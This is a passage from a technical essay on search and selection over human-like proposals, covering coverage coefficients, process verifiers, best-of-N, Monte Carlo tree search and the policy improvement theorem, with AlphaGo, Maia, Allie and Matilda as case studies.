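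### Coverage, and the step that hardly anyone proposes

The argument so far relies on the proposer giving each needed step a reasonable probability. Coverage is how well it does this, and researchers measure it by comparing the proposer with a target, an ideal system that produces good solutions.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) defines two coverage coefficients. The sequence-level coefficient is the largest ratio of the target's probability for a complete output to the proposer's. The action-level coefficient is the largest such ratio for a single step, given the steps before it. Low coefficients mean good coverage. If the target always gives the right solution in the 20-step example, the sequence-level coefficient is 5^20 and the action-level coefficient is 5.

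These coefficients determine the running time of simple sampling methods. When the system accepts or rejects complete outputs, the running time grows with the sequence-level coefficient. When it accepts or rejects individual steps using a perfect evaluator, the running time grows with the action-level coefficient multiplied by the number of steps (5 × 20 = 100 here). The action-level coefficient is never larger than the sequence-level one and can be exponentially smaller.

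A maximum can be too strict, because one strange output may determine it. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, allow for exceptions by choosing a number M and measuring the share of the target's output that is at least M times as likely under the target as under the proposer. M is roughly the number of samples we can draw, so this is the share of good outputs that we will probably miss.

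If the tenth step in the example instead has a probability of one in a million, while the other 19 stay at 0.2, the chance of solving the problem with 32 candidates per step falls from 98% to about 3 in 100,000. All 32 candidates for the tenth step are almost always wrong, so the system keeps a wrong one and continues from a position that cannot lead to the solution. If it draws candidates one at a time until one is correct, it needs about a million for that step and 95 for all the others. Whole-solution selection would need about 2 × 10^19 complete attempts. Step-level selection still needs far fewer samples, but nearly all of them go to the one rare step, and no number would be enough if that step had zero probability.

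Splitting the rare step into smaller ones can reduce the number of proposals needed. Five smaller steps with a probability of about 6% each would take only about 80 proposals in total, if the evaluator could recognise each correct one.

Poor coverage also magnifies the evaluator's mistakes, as Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved. They define a coverage coefficient C as the ratio of the target's probability to the proposer's, averaged over the target's outputs. They consider any method that draws complete outputs and sees only their scores and their probabilities under the proposer. For each such method, there is a case where the result falls short of the target by at least

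¼ × √(C × ε²),

where ε² is the evaluator's mean squared error on the proposer's ordinary outputs.

Suppose the evaluator is wrong only about outputs that the proposer writes one time in C. An error of size e on those outputs adds only e²/C to the mean squared error, so a large mistake hardly shows up in tests on ordinary outputs. But the system may be looking for exactly these rare outputs. In the 20-step example, the error on the right solution could be √C = 5^10, or nearly ten million, times the root-mean-square error, so good average accuracy would be almost no evidence that the evaluator scores that solution correctly.

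Drawing more samples can therefore make the result worse. Huang and colleagues ran best-of-N on school mathematics problems with an imperfect reward model. As N increased, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising. Sriraman and Block are more optimistic about best-of-N. They measure success by how often the output beats an ordinary sample, and the evaluator's quality by how often it ranks two ordinary samples correctly. Under those definitions, they prove that best-of-N is optimal if N is well chosen, though too large an N can still do harm. This is reassuring for everyday uses of best-of-N, but drawing 95 trillion samples would be safe only with an almost perfect evaluator.

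### Theorems about step verifiers

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies proposers that write a string one token at a time. A process verifier checks whether an unfinished string can still be completed acceptably. In the paper's simplest case, the proposer flips a fair coin for each of D digits, and only a string of D zeros is acceptable. Rejecting only complete strings takes D × 2^D calls to the proposer on average, while rejecting single digits with a perfect process verifier takes 2D. For 20 digits, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40.

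Botta and colleagues also prove two theorems about how hard generation can be without a process verifier. In the first, a string is acceptable if it contains an even number of ones, which is easy to check. But unless the string begins with a secret opening of D−1 digits, the proposer always adds a last digit that makes the number of ones odd. Any method needs at least 2^(D−1) calls on average in the worst case, because only trying the exact opening reveals it.

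The second theorem shows that generation can be hard even when the proposer has no secrets. The task is to choose numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total, a version of the knapsack problem. Anyone can check an answer by adding up the numbers, but finding one is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

A perfect process verifier would make the knapsack task easy for the proposer, but the verifier would have to solve a knapsack problem itself to determine whether a partial choice can still reach the total. In the task with the secret opening, a verifier that checks only the rule about even numbers would not help, because it would accept every unfinished string. A useful verifier would also have to account for how the proposer was going to continue. The queen sacrifice raised the same difficulty, since its value depends on who will play the later moves.

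Rohatgi and colleagues start with an evaluator that gives each unfinished solution its true value, the average final score if the proposer completes the solution alone. If the system chooses each step with probability proportional to the proposer's probability times the value after that step, its outputs follow the target distribution exactly. They then show how small errors in the values can spoil the result.

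In one example, the proposer writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random, and any string without a *c* is acceptable. The evaluator is correct except that it slightly overrates strings ending in *a*. Every output is acceptable, but the proportion of *a*'s is too high, and the bias becomes more obvious as the strings get longer. With an error of 10%, a string of 20 letters has about half an extra *a*, too little to notice. A string of 2,000 letters has about 48 extra, roughly twice the normal random variation.

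Selection fails more completely in a second example, where the evaluator's values are always within a factor of two of the truth but are one step late, so they don't reflect the newest step. All the candidates for the next step then receive the same score, and the system behaves just like the proposer.

The delayed values are still useful because they reveal a bad step one move later. Rohatgi and colleagues use this in their algorithm VGB, which sometimes goes back and removes a step. Their main theorem assumes that the evaluator scores finished solutions exactly and that its value for every unfinished solution is within a fixed factor of the true value. VGB can then come as close to the target distribution as desired. The number of moves in each run grows roughly with the square of the solution's length, and because some runs end on an unfinished solution, the total number of moves grows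 roughly with the cube. Each move may also require a number of samples proportional to the action-level coverage coefficient. VGB is therefore much slower than step-level selection with a perfect evaluator, but the computation it needs no longer grows exponentially with length.

A second theorem covers evaluators that are accurate only on average over the target's outputs, and it does not require exact final scores. Its weaker guarantee is that VGB gives most of the target's typical outputs a probability not too far below the target's own, so the system may have to run VGB many times and choose the best result.

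Estimating a value to within a fixed factor is hard when the value is tiny. In the 20-step example, the true value of a right first step is the chance that the proposer will find the other 19 alone, which is 0.2^19, or about 5 × 10^-14. The value of a wrong first step is zero. An evaluator that gave both steps a value of zero would have a tiny absolute error but would be useless for choosing between them. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a small absolute error is not enough, in general, for any efficient algorithm to give a meaningful guarantee.

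A common way to train a value function is to let the proposer finish many solutions and record how they turn out. Starting from the right first step, the proposer would need about 19 trillion attempts to succeed once, so training the evaluator would require the kind of enormous sampling that selecting steps was meant to avoid. Training could begin near the end of the problem, where one attempt in five succeeds from the 19th step, and work backwards, but someone would first have to supply partial solutions that were right up to that point. Otherwise, the evaluator needs another source of knowledge about which steps are good, such as a person who understands the problem.

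## When repeated selection is tree search and when it is not

The steps a proposer might suggest form a tree whose root is the starting position. Each candidate step is a branch, and each complete solution is a path from the root to a leaf. A tree search explores several branches before it chooses one. The simplest step-level selection follows a single path, so it can match a full search only if the evaluator's scores already reflect what lies further along each branch.

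Suppose a chess player can make a quiet move, capture a pawn or sacrifice a rook. People choose the sacrifice 5% of the time. It forces checkmate if the player then finds two follow-up moves, which people find 40% and 30% of the time. Any other follow-up loses. The opponent has only one legal reply at each point, so only the player's choices matter. For simplicity, we assume that after either of the other first moves, the player's winning chances stay the same however they continue. A person plays the sacrifice and both follow-ups with probability 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.006, or 0.6%.

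| First move | Human probability | Material afterwards | Winning chance if a person plays on | Winning chance with best play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | 60% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Pawn capture | 35% | +1 | 60% | 60% |
| Rook sacrifice | 5% | −5 | 12% | 100% |

An evaluator that counts material ranks the sacrifice last. Looking two moves ahead before counting doesn't change the ranking, because the player is still a rook down. Looking three moves ahead reaches the checkmate, so the sacrifice ranks first.

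### Greedy selection

Greedy selection takes the highest-scoring candidate at every step. Replacing the material count with a value function does not necessarily make it choose the rook sacrifice. The value of that move, like that of the earlier queen sacrifice, depends on who plays the later moves. If a person plays them, the sacrifice wins only 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of the time, so greedy selection with an evaluator that predicted human play perfectly would capture the pawn instead.

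If the value function assumes best play, the sacrifice scores 100% and greedy selection picks it immediately. In general, a system that always takes the step with the highest value under best play is already playing optimally, so a search would not improve its choices.

But values that assume best play can mislead a system that cannot play that well. Suppose the system samples three human-like candidates at each move after the sacrifice. It has a 78% chance of sampling the first follow-up and a 66% chance of sampling the second, so it wins only 52% of the time, and capturing the pawn would have been better. With five candidates per move, it wins 77% of the time, and the sacrifice is the better choice.

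### Beam search and backtracking

Beam search keeps several partial solutions instead of one. At each level of the tree, it extends every solution it has kept, scores the results, and keeps the best w, where w is the beam width.

Suppose every position in the example offers three human-like candidates. A beam of width three keeps all three first moves. After the second move there are nine lines, and the six that began with the quiet move or the capture all have more material than the three that began with the sacrifice. The beam discards all three sacrifice lines one move before the checkmate. To be sure of keeping the right one, it would have to keep all nine lines. An evaluator that predicts human play gives the right follow-up a 30% chance of winning, which ranks that line seventh, so a width of seven is enough.

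Beam search keeps the best w partial lines at each level, so it can keep a line whose latest step looks somewhat worse than its rivals. But if a good line falls outside the best w at any level, the search drops it and never returns to it.

A system that backtracks follows one branch until it fails, then returns to the last choice and tries another. This works best when failure can be detected early. In the eight queens puzzle, where the aim is to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, a program can abandon an arrangement as soon as two queens attack each other, because adding more queens cannot remove the conflict.

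A backtracking program that looked for a forced checkmate within three moves would find the rook sacrifice after visiting at most 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 positions. Its evaluator would only need to recognise checkmate. But with such a simple evaluator, the program may have to visit the whole tree, and a 40-step problem with three candidates per step has about 10^19 complete paths. The VGB algorithm, described earlier, reduces the amount of searching by using value estimates to decide when to go back.

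Backtracking also requires steps that the system can undo or simulate. A chess program tries moves in memory, and a model writing a letter can delete a sentence, but an agent cannot take back a letter it has sent. When actions are irreversible, selection amounts to tree search only if the system can predict each candidate's consequences before it acts.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search keeps every branch available but spends most of its computation on the promising ones. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version in AlphaGo. Before each real move, the program runs many simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and chooses moves down the tree until it reaches a position it has not yet explored. The evaluator scores that position, and the program includes the score in the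 average for every move on the path. After the last simulation, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

Within a simulation, the program chooses the move with the highest score under a formula called PUCT:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average result so far of move a in position s, and P(s, a) is the prior. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, N(s) is the total for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that have a high prior and that the search has rarely tried. A move's bonus shrinks when the search tries it and slowly grows when the search tries other moves.

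Suppose the search has run 100 simulations from the position in the example, with c = 1 and human probabilities as the prior. It has tried the quiet move 38 times, the capture 62 times and the sacrifice not at all. An untried move has a Q of zero.

| Move | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | 0.50 | 0.60 × 10 / 39 = 0.154 | 0.654 |
| Pawn capture | 0.60 | 0.35 × 10 / 63 = 0.056 | 0.656 |
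| Rook sacrifice | 0 | 0.05 × 10 / 1 = 0.500 | 0.500 |

The capture has the highest score by a small margin, so the next simulation tries it again. But the sacrifice's bonus keeps growing, and after about 165 simulations its score overtakes the other two. If the evaluator assumes best play, it returns a value of 1, and the following simulations all go to the sacrifice. If it assumes human play, it returns 0.12, and the search does not try the sacrifice again until about the 400th simulation.

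With enough simulations, the search will find the checkmate under either evaluator, but the number needed can be extremely large. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) analyses a chain of D choices. At each one, the player can stop and collect a reward or continue. When D is 20, stopping immediately gives a reward of 0.95, stopping one step later gives 0.90, and so on down to zero. Only a player who continues all 20 times receives the full reward of 1. This resembles a sacrifice in which the player gives up a little more at every move until the last.

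Orseau and Munos prove a lower bound on the number of simulations AlphaGo's search rule needs, with equal priors, before it first reaches the full reward. For 20 two-way choices and c = 4, their formula gives at least 2^256 simulations, or about 10^77, whereas trying every possible sequence would take about a million. The search takes this long because it relies on average rewards, and each time it stops early it records a decent reward, which makes continuing look worse.

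The bound describes a worst case, and it assumes that the program keeps revisiting finished lines. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) notes that results of this kind do not explain why such searches succeed in Go with a limited number of simulations. Good lines in real games usually show some promise before the end. But the method works poorly on tasks in which progress looks like failure until the last step, and a human prior makes it work even worse if people avoid such steps.

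People do find long sacrifices, apparently without searching much. *Reasoning is not search*, a blog post about a rook sacrifice in an online chess game, explains how its author found the move. The rook had to leave its square to open a line for the bishop, but most rook moves would have let the opponent check with the queen and then block the attack. Only three avoided this, and one allowed a different defence. The author argues that human reasoning mostly works by finding such constraints until little remains to search. A commenter replies that a tree search also stays small if it considers good moves early.

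The post suggests that a human prior contains some of this reasoning. A player who gives up a rook has usually seen what comes next, so a proposer trained on such games may rate the right follow-ups much higher after a sacrifice than in similar positions. If so, less search is needed after the first move.

### How the prior and the values trade off

The PUCT formula began as a rule of thumb. Grill and colleagues explained much of its behaviour in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020). If y(a) is the share of simulations that go to move a, the search approximately chooses these shares to maximise

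Σ Q(a) y(a) − λ × KL(P‖y).

The first term is the average value of the moves, and the second is a penalty for departing from the prior P. The weight of the penalty is

λ = c√N / (number of moves + N),

which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. For fixed values, the best shares are λP(a)/(α − Q(a)), where α is the number that makes them add up to 1.

In the example, λ is about 0.097 after 100 simulations, and the formula gives 37.6% to the quiet move, 61.7% to the capture and 0.7% to the sacrifice, close to the actual counts of 38, 62 and 0. In a real search the values change as the tree grows, so the actual shares always lag behind those the formula gives.

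In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) use the result with a prior trained on human games. They point out that the search makes this trade-off at every position in the tree, not only at the root. The search approaches the human prior as c grows and greedy selection by value as c falls to zero. With c = 10 in the example, the shares after 100 simulations would be about 59%, 38% and 3%, close to the human probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%.

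The penalty keeps the search less close to human play than this description suggests. It measures the divergence from the prior to the search, so it mainly penalizes the search for neglecting moves that people favor, and it barely distinguishes a rare move from an extremely rare one. If the search gives 98% of its simulations to one move, the penalty is about 3.9 nats whether people play that move one time in a thousand or one time in a million. The divergence in the other direction, from the search to the prior, would be 6.7 nats in the first case and 13.4 in the second.

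So once the search has found that a move is very good, a tiny probability under the human prior does little to stop the search from choosing it. The prior mainly matters earlier, when it makes the search slow to try the move.

### The policy improvement theorem

There is a general reason to expect step-level selection to help. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Let v(s) be the average result of following policy π from state s, and let q(s, a) be the average result of taking action a once and then following π. The policy improvement theorem concerns a second policy, π′. If

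q(s, π′(s)) ≥ v(s) in every state s,

then following π′ from any state gives a result at least as good, on average, as following π.

The proof replaces one step at a time. By assumption, a system that uses π′ for the first step and π for the rest does at least as well as π. The same assumption applies in the state it reaches, so it can also use π′ for the second step without doing worse. If it continues like this, it follows π′ throughout.

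A greedy system always meets the condition, since the best action is at least as good as the average one. So choosing the action with the highest value under human play at every step never does worse than human play. It does strictly better from at least one state unless human play is already optimal.

In the chess example, a person wins 0.6 × 50% + 0.35 × 60% + 0.05 × 12% = 51.6% of the time. Greedy selection by human-play values captures the pawn and wins 60% of the time. This is an improvement, as the theorem guarantees, but the system has missed a forced checkmate. *Dynamic Programming*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, states that "in general only an improvement is guaranteed". It also gives an example where one round is enough. On a grid of 16 squares, a walker who moves at random takes between 14 and 22 steps on average to reach one of two corners,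 depending on the starting square. A walker who selects greedily by the random walker's values always takes the shortest route, which is never more than three steps.

The theorem doesn't specify the size of the gain, so one round of improvement on an average player may produce a perfect player or one only slightly better than before. It doesn't guarantee that the result will beat the best human.

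A second round can find what the first missed. The improved chess system never reaches the position after the sacrifice, but it would play that position correctly. It would choose the first follow-up, because 30% is better than zero, and then the checkmate. If the evaluator learns how this system's games would turn out, instead of a person's, it gives the sacrifice a value of 100%, and greedy selection by the new values chooses it.

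Repeating the two stages, evaluation and improvement, is called policy iteration. If there are finitely many states and actions and the values are exact, it reaches an optimal policy after a finite number of rounds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, as following the same loop. AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero also retrain their priors, but in the chess example the second round needs only a new evaluator. The proposer can stay the same, and people would still make the three winning moves 5%, 40% and 30% of the time.

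Looking further ahead is another way to get past the first round. In *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) consider planning over a chosen set of states, using the old policy's values wherever a plan leaves the set. They prove that the best such plan does at least as well as one greedy step followed by the old policy. If the set includes every position within three moves of the start, the best plan includes the sacrifice. *Beyond the One Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines a range of lookahead policies, from one step to unlimited, and shows that policy iteration with any of them reaches the optimum.

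More lookahead is not always better. *Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains* (2024) applies lookahead to choosing words. Its method tries each possible next word, completes the text greedily from there, and keeps the word whose completion is most probable. The result is never less probable than the text that greedy selection alone would write. Deeper lookahead keeps this guarantee but can produce less probable text than shallower lookahead. The known examples of this are mostly artificial.

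All these guarantees assume exact values. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, a system inherits the guarantee if it plays each candidate out with the old policy and averages the results, but not if it takes its scores from an arbitrary evaluator, such as a material count, because those scores may not be the value of any policy. Oren and colleagues similarly note that greedy selection by estimated values always improves the estimated score but may worsen the true result.

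The theorem also compares the new policy only with the one it started from. *On-line Policy Iteration with Policy Switching for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) observes that starting from a better policy does not ensure a better result. A proposer and value function based on grandmasters might therefore gain less from selection than a pair based on club players, and could in principle end up weaker. In games, the theorem treats the opponent as a fixed part of the environment, so a system that improves against typical human replies may do worse against an opponent that replies differently.

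### Hard filters and soft priors

A system can use predictions of human moves to limit its search in two ways. A hard filter removes every move outside the human-like set, for instance by keeping only the k moves that people are most likely to play. A soft prior only changes the order in which the search tries moves. Silver and colleagues mention earlier Go programs of both kinds. AlphaGo's tree has an entry for every legal move, so its prior is soft.

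Only a hard filter strictly selects among human-like moves. If the filter in the chess example keeps the two most likely moves, the system will never play the sacrifice, however long it searches. Under a soft prior, the moves the search can reach depend on the number of simulations. With c = 1 and a best alternative worth 0.6, the search first tries a move of human probability P after roughly (0.6/P)² simulations. AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations would reach moves that people play about 1.5% of the time or more. A move that people play one time in a thousand would take about 360,000 simulations, and one that they play one time in a million would take about 360 billion.

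Giving such a system a hundred times more computing power therefore lowers its threshold for human-likeness to about a tenth of what it was, perhaps without the developer intending it. This weakens any safety argument that relies on the prior. A hard filter's threshold does not change with computing power.

But a hard filter that keeps only the k most likely moves defines "human-like" poorly. When a player has one obvious recapture, a filter that keeps ten moves may include some that almost nobody would play. When 30 moves are equally natural, it rejects 20 of them. Requiring a minimum probability instead avoids both problems.

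Keeping only the most likely moves can also break the guarantee of the policy improvement theorem. Suppose people play a losing move 40% of the time and each of two winning moves 30% of the time. They win 60% of the time, but a system restricted to the single most likely move always loses. Sampling candidates from the proposer avoids this problem. The best of several samples, chosen using each move's exact value under human play, is on average at least as good as a single sample, which is what a person would have played.

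If the search also filters the opponent's moves, considering only human-like replies, it may choose a line that fails against a reply no person would find. That might be acceptable against people but would be dangerous against a chess engine. A designer can leave the opponent's moves unfiltered without making the system's own moves any less human-like.

The designer could also let the search explore any move but restrict the system to playing those that pass the filter. The search would then act as part of the evaluator, and every step the system took would still be human-like. But the system might reject the best human-like plan if the search evaluated moves as though the system could later play ones the filter forbids. To avoid this, the search would have to apply the filter to the system's own future moves too.

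## Chess and Go programs that search over predicted human moves

Chess and Go are good tests of selection among human-like moves because there are records of millions of human games to imitate, and matches measure playing strength directly. Several programs search over moves suggested by a model of human play, but they learn to evaluate positions in different ways. AlphaGo learned from human games which moves to consider, and learned to judge positions largely by playing against itself. Two later chess systems, Allie and a version of Maia with added search, learned to do both from human games. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, used no human games.

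### AlphaGo's human prior

AlphaGo's prior came from a neural network that Silver and colleagues trained on about 30 million positions from 160,000 games by high-ranked players (6 to 9 dan) on an online Go server. In positions it had not seen, the most accurate version of the network ranked the player's actual move first 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% in earlier research.

The network that AlphaGo used in matches predicted human moves with 55.4% accuracy and took about 5 milliseconds per prediction. The most accurate network took about 55 milliseconds because it averaged its predictions over eight rotations and reflections of the board. It won 69% of games against the match network when neither used search, but only 5% when both guided a search with the same time limit, because its search could examine far fewer positions.

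Silver and colleagues also trained a copy of the network by having it play against earlier versions of itself. Without search, this copy beat the original in more than 80% of games, but AlphaGo played better with the original as its prior. The researchers say this is presumably because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on the single best one. If so, the range of moves a network proposes can matter more than how well it plays on its own, because a search is slow to try moves to which the prior gives a very low probability.

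AlphaGo's evaluator depended much less on human data. Silver and colleagues first trained a value network, which predicts the winner from a position, on the human games. It memorised the results, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. They then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the stronger network had played against itself, and the error was 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new positions. AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, a fast simulated game played from the position to the end. The rollouts used a much simpler model of human play, which predicted only 24.2% of human moves.

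Silver and colleagues removed parts of the program and measured the effect in Elo ratings, where a player with a 230-point advantage should win 79% of games:

| Version | Prior | Evaluator | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | Human-trained network | Value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
| No value network | Human-trained network | Rollouts | 2,416 |
| No rollouts | Human-trained network | Value network | 2,177 |
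| No prior network | Simple pattern model | Value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
| No search | Human-trained network | None | 1,517 |

The full program is 1,373 points above the human-trained network alone, which corresponds to odds of about 2,700 to 1 in a single game.

The version without a value network comes closest to selecting moves using only human play. Apart from the rules and some hand-coded patterns, everything it used came from human games. Search raised its rating by about 900 points, putting it well above the best commercial program, which was rated 1,929. But Fan Hui, the European champion, was rated 2,908, and their ratings imply that this version would win only about 6% of games against him. The comparison is rough, since most of the ratings come from games between programs. Still, it suggests that human moves and human-based evaluation were not enough, at this speed, to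 reach professional level.

The self-play value network added another 474 points, and a version that ran on many machines reached 3,140. In October 2015 that version won all five of its formal games against Fan Hui but lost two of five faster informal games.

### Move 37

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016 had larger networks. Its value network learned from games that the full program, including its search, had played against itself. Shortly after the match, Google wrote, based on its own data, that move 37 in the second game had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* repeats the figure, and Google Arts & Culture quotes Fan Hui as saying that the number came from AlphaGo's calculations.

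The figure is therefore a model's prediction, not a count of how often people have played the move. A count was probably impossible, since the exact position is unlikely to have occurred before. Researchers could take all the moves to which a network gives a probability of one in 10,000 and check whether people play about that fraction of them. A network that passed this test could still be wrong about one unusual move.

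Google gave the same 1 in 10,000 estimate for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win. People play moves this unlikely fairly often, because a typical Go position has about 250 legal moves. If 200 of them each had a probability of 1 in 10,000, people would play one of the 200 about 2% of the time, or once or twice a game. Most of those moves would be mistakes. Move 37 was special because it was also very good.

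This makes it hard to call move 37 human-like in any useful sense. A screen set at 1% would reject it. A proposer that sampled 32 candidates would include it about 0.3% of the time and would need about 6,900 samples for an even chance of including it. A threshold low enough to admit the move would also admit many moves that people play only by accident. Move 78 would need the same threshold, so a strict screen would also exclude some of the best human play.

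AlphaGo could play move 37 because its prior was soft. The program scored positions from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, and an untried move started at zero. In the published version, the constant c in the PUCT formula was 5. Suppose the best alternative had a 60% chance of winning, or 0.2 on this scale. The search would first try a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 after about

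(0.2 / (5 × 0.0001))² = 160,000 simulations.

With a 55% alternative, it would take 40,000 simulations. These figures are rough, partly because AlphaGo rescaled the network's probabilities before using them. But each processor thread could play about 1,000 rollouts a second, and the version that played Fan Hui had 1,202 processors, so a search of this size probably took seconds. With the settings in the earlier chess example, where c was 1 and scores ran from 0 to 1, the same move would have needed about 36 million simulations. Settings like these can therefore determine which unlikely moves a program can play.

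If the search ran for long enough, a modest advantage in value may have been enough for AlphaGo's move 37 to overcome its low human probability, although the blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that the move's value must have been very high. The greater difficulty is that AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most, so a move it discovers late has to catch up in number of tries. The match version helped such moves somewhat by searching for longer whenever the most-tried move was not the one with the highest value.

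Hassabis (2026), who leads Google DeepMind, presents the move in *From games to biology and beyond* as a sign that AlphaGo could "go beyond mimicking human experts". He also writes that the program considered only the most promising paths. Those paths included at least one to which its model of human play had given a very low probability.

Move 37 is therefore poor evidence that human-like steps can produce superhuman play, but it is not strong evidence against that idea either. Google's estimate covers only one of AlphaGo's moves in five games, and the program might have beaten Lee with ordinary-looking moves alone.

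### Programs that learn everything from human games

Maia is a family of chess models that McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced in 2020 to predict human moves without search. Each model was trained on games by players in a narrow rating range. Jacob and colleagues used three of the models, covering ratings of 1100–1199, 1500–1599 and 1900–1999, each trained on about 10 million online games.

The weakest Maia models, when limited to their most likely moves, seem to play better than the people they imitate, as Zhang and colleagues' model did in *Transcendence*. This advantage fades as the imitated players get stronger. According to Jacob and colleagues, Maia1900 plays clearly worse than people rated around 1950, except in bullet games, where players have almost no time to plan. Go models trained on top players' games also play worse than those players. Imitation seems to capture strong players'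 intuition better than their calculation.

Jacob and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo tree search of 50 simulations for each move, using the human-trained model as both prior and evaluator. The search raised Maia1900's accuracy in predicting the moves of players in its own rating range from 53.2% to 54.3%. At best, it raised Maia1100's accuracy from 51.1% to 51.3%. A Go model trained on professional games improved from 57.8% to 58.5%.

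The gains are small but notable, because selecting moves for quality could easily have made the program less human. That happened at the lowest setting of c, where the prior had too little influence and every model predicted human moves less accurately than it had without search. At moderate settings, search helped most in predicting players rated higher than those the model had learned from. A little search over a club player's predicted moves seems to change them in roughly the way that improvement would.

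The search also made the programs much stronger. Jacob and colleagues ran 1,000 games at each setting against the same model without search. At some settings, the programs won more than 90% of the games and still predicted human moves better than the model alone did. A 90% score corresponds to an advantage of about 380 Elo points. Both sides chose moves at random in proportion to their probabilities, so part of the gain may have come from fewer blunders.

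The researchers did not test the programs against people. They put Maia1900 hundreds of points below the players it imitates, so a gain of this size might bring it level with them or slightly ahead. Selecting among human moves with a human-trained evaluator did improve the program, but left it far from superhuman. However, 50 simulations is a very small search, and the experiment does not show how much a longer search would help.

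Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, describes the design of Allie, a 2025 chess program that extends the same approach. Allie uses a language-model architecture trained on human games to predict the next move, the winner and how long the player will think. The move predictions serve as the prior for a tree search, and the winner predictions are used to evaluate positions. The number of simulations is proportional to the predicted thinking time, so Allie searches longer in positions where a person would think longer.

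*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* reports that Allie reached about grandmaster strength. This supports the selection argument better than AlphaGo's success does, because Allie did not learn its evaluations from a stronger player or from self-play. The result suggests that a search using human proposals and human-based evaluations can reach at least the upper end of the human range. It does not show how strong such a search could become, because Allie is meant to play like a person and tying its search to human thinking time limits how much selection it can do.

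### Choosing among a human model's top moves

All these searches used soft priors. The system Carlson calls Matilda comes closer to a hard filter. For each position, Maia-3, a recent successor to the original Maia models, picks the 16 moves people are most likely to play. The chess engine Stockfish scores those moves, and a small third model adjusts their probabilities using the outputs of both. Matilda is meant to predict the move a strong player chose, not to find the best one.

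Carlson tested the system on about 1.56 million decisions by online players rated 2500 or higher. The player's move was among Maia-3's top 16 in 99.9% of decisions by players rated 2500 to 2800, and in 99.7% by those rated 3000 or higher.

This nearly perfect coverage comes from keeping the top 16 moves, which is almost half of the about 35 legal moves in a chess position. Stricter filters lose much more. The table uses Carlson's counts for all the decisions. Its last column makes the simplifying assumption that each move has the same independent chance of falling outside the filter.

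| Moves the filter keeps | Strong players' moves that it includes | Chance that it includes all 40 of a player's moves in a game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0% | about 1 in 200 million |
| 2 | 80.3% | about 1 in 6,500 |
| 5 | 95.3% | 14% |
| 16 | 99.8% | 94% |

In most games by strong players, a five-move filter would therefore exclude at least one of the moves they played. A 16-move filter avoids this, but in many positions it includes a few moves that hardly anyone would choose.

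The table measures coverage of the moves people play, which may not be the best available. Stockfish scored only the 16 candidates, so we can't tell from these data how often a better move was left out.

These data indicate how much an evaluator can gain by choosing among the 16 candidate moves. In about 49,000 decisions by players rated 2800 or higher, the move Maia-3 predicted as most likely was at least a pawn worse than the candidate Stockfish rated highest about 5% of the time. A program that always played Maia-3's most likely move would make about two such mistakes in 40 moves. In those cases, the players chose a different move 69% of the time, and those rated 3000 or higher did so 83% of the time.

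Even these players chose the candidate move that Stockfish rated highest in only about half of all positions. If each choice were independent, they would do so for 40 moves in a row in about four of every ten trillion games. A program that always chose Stockfish's highest-rated candidate would therefore play games that no person is likely to play, even though every move would be among the human model's top 16.

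Carlson trained two versions of the system on the same data, one with the engine scores and one without, to find out what the scores contributed to prediction. He compared them by average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the moves people make. The scores reduced it by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 5.1% for those rated 2900 to 3000 and 9.6% for those above 3000. Lc0, an engine of a different design, gave similar results except in the top group, where the reduction was 6.6%.

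The improvement was largest, at 41%, when Maia-3's top prediction was a serious mistake and the player chose Stockfish's move instead. When players chose some other move, the scores made the predictions about 4% worse. Carlson's explanation is that a model trained to recognise patterns misses tactical errors, which the strongest players catch by calculating a few moves carefully, and that the engine supplies this calculation.

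Three features of the chess data weaken this explanation. First, Carlson had no engine scores for blitz games by players below 2800, and blitz made up most of the data, so the small gains for those players are not evidence that engine scores would have failed to help. Second, Maia-3's training grouped everyone above 2600 together, so the scores may partly compensate for a poor model of elite players. Third, some players may have been using engines. Between 76% and 98% of the original data for ratings above 3000 came from declared chess programs or from accounts the site had flagged for breaking its rules. Carlson removed all of this data, but any remaining cheaters would make engine scores look useful for predicting people.

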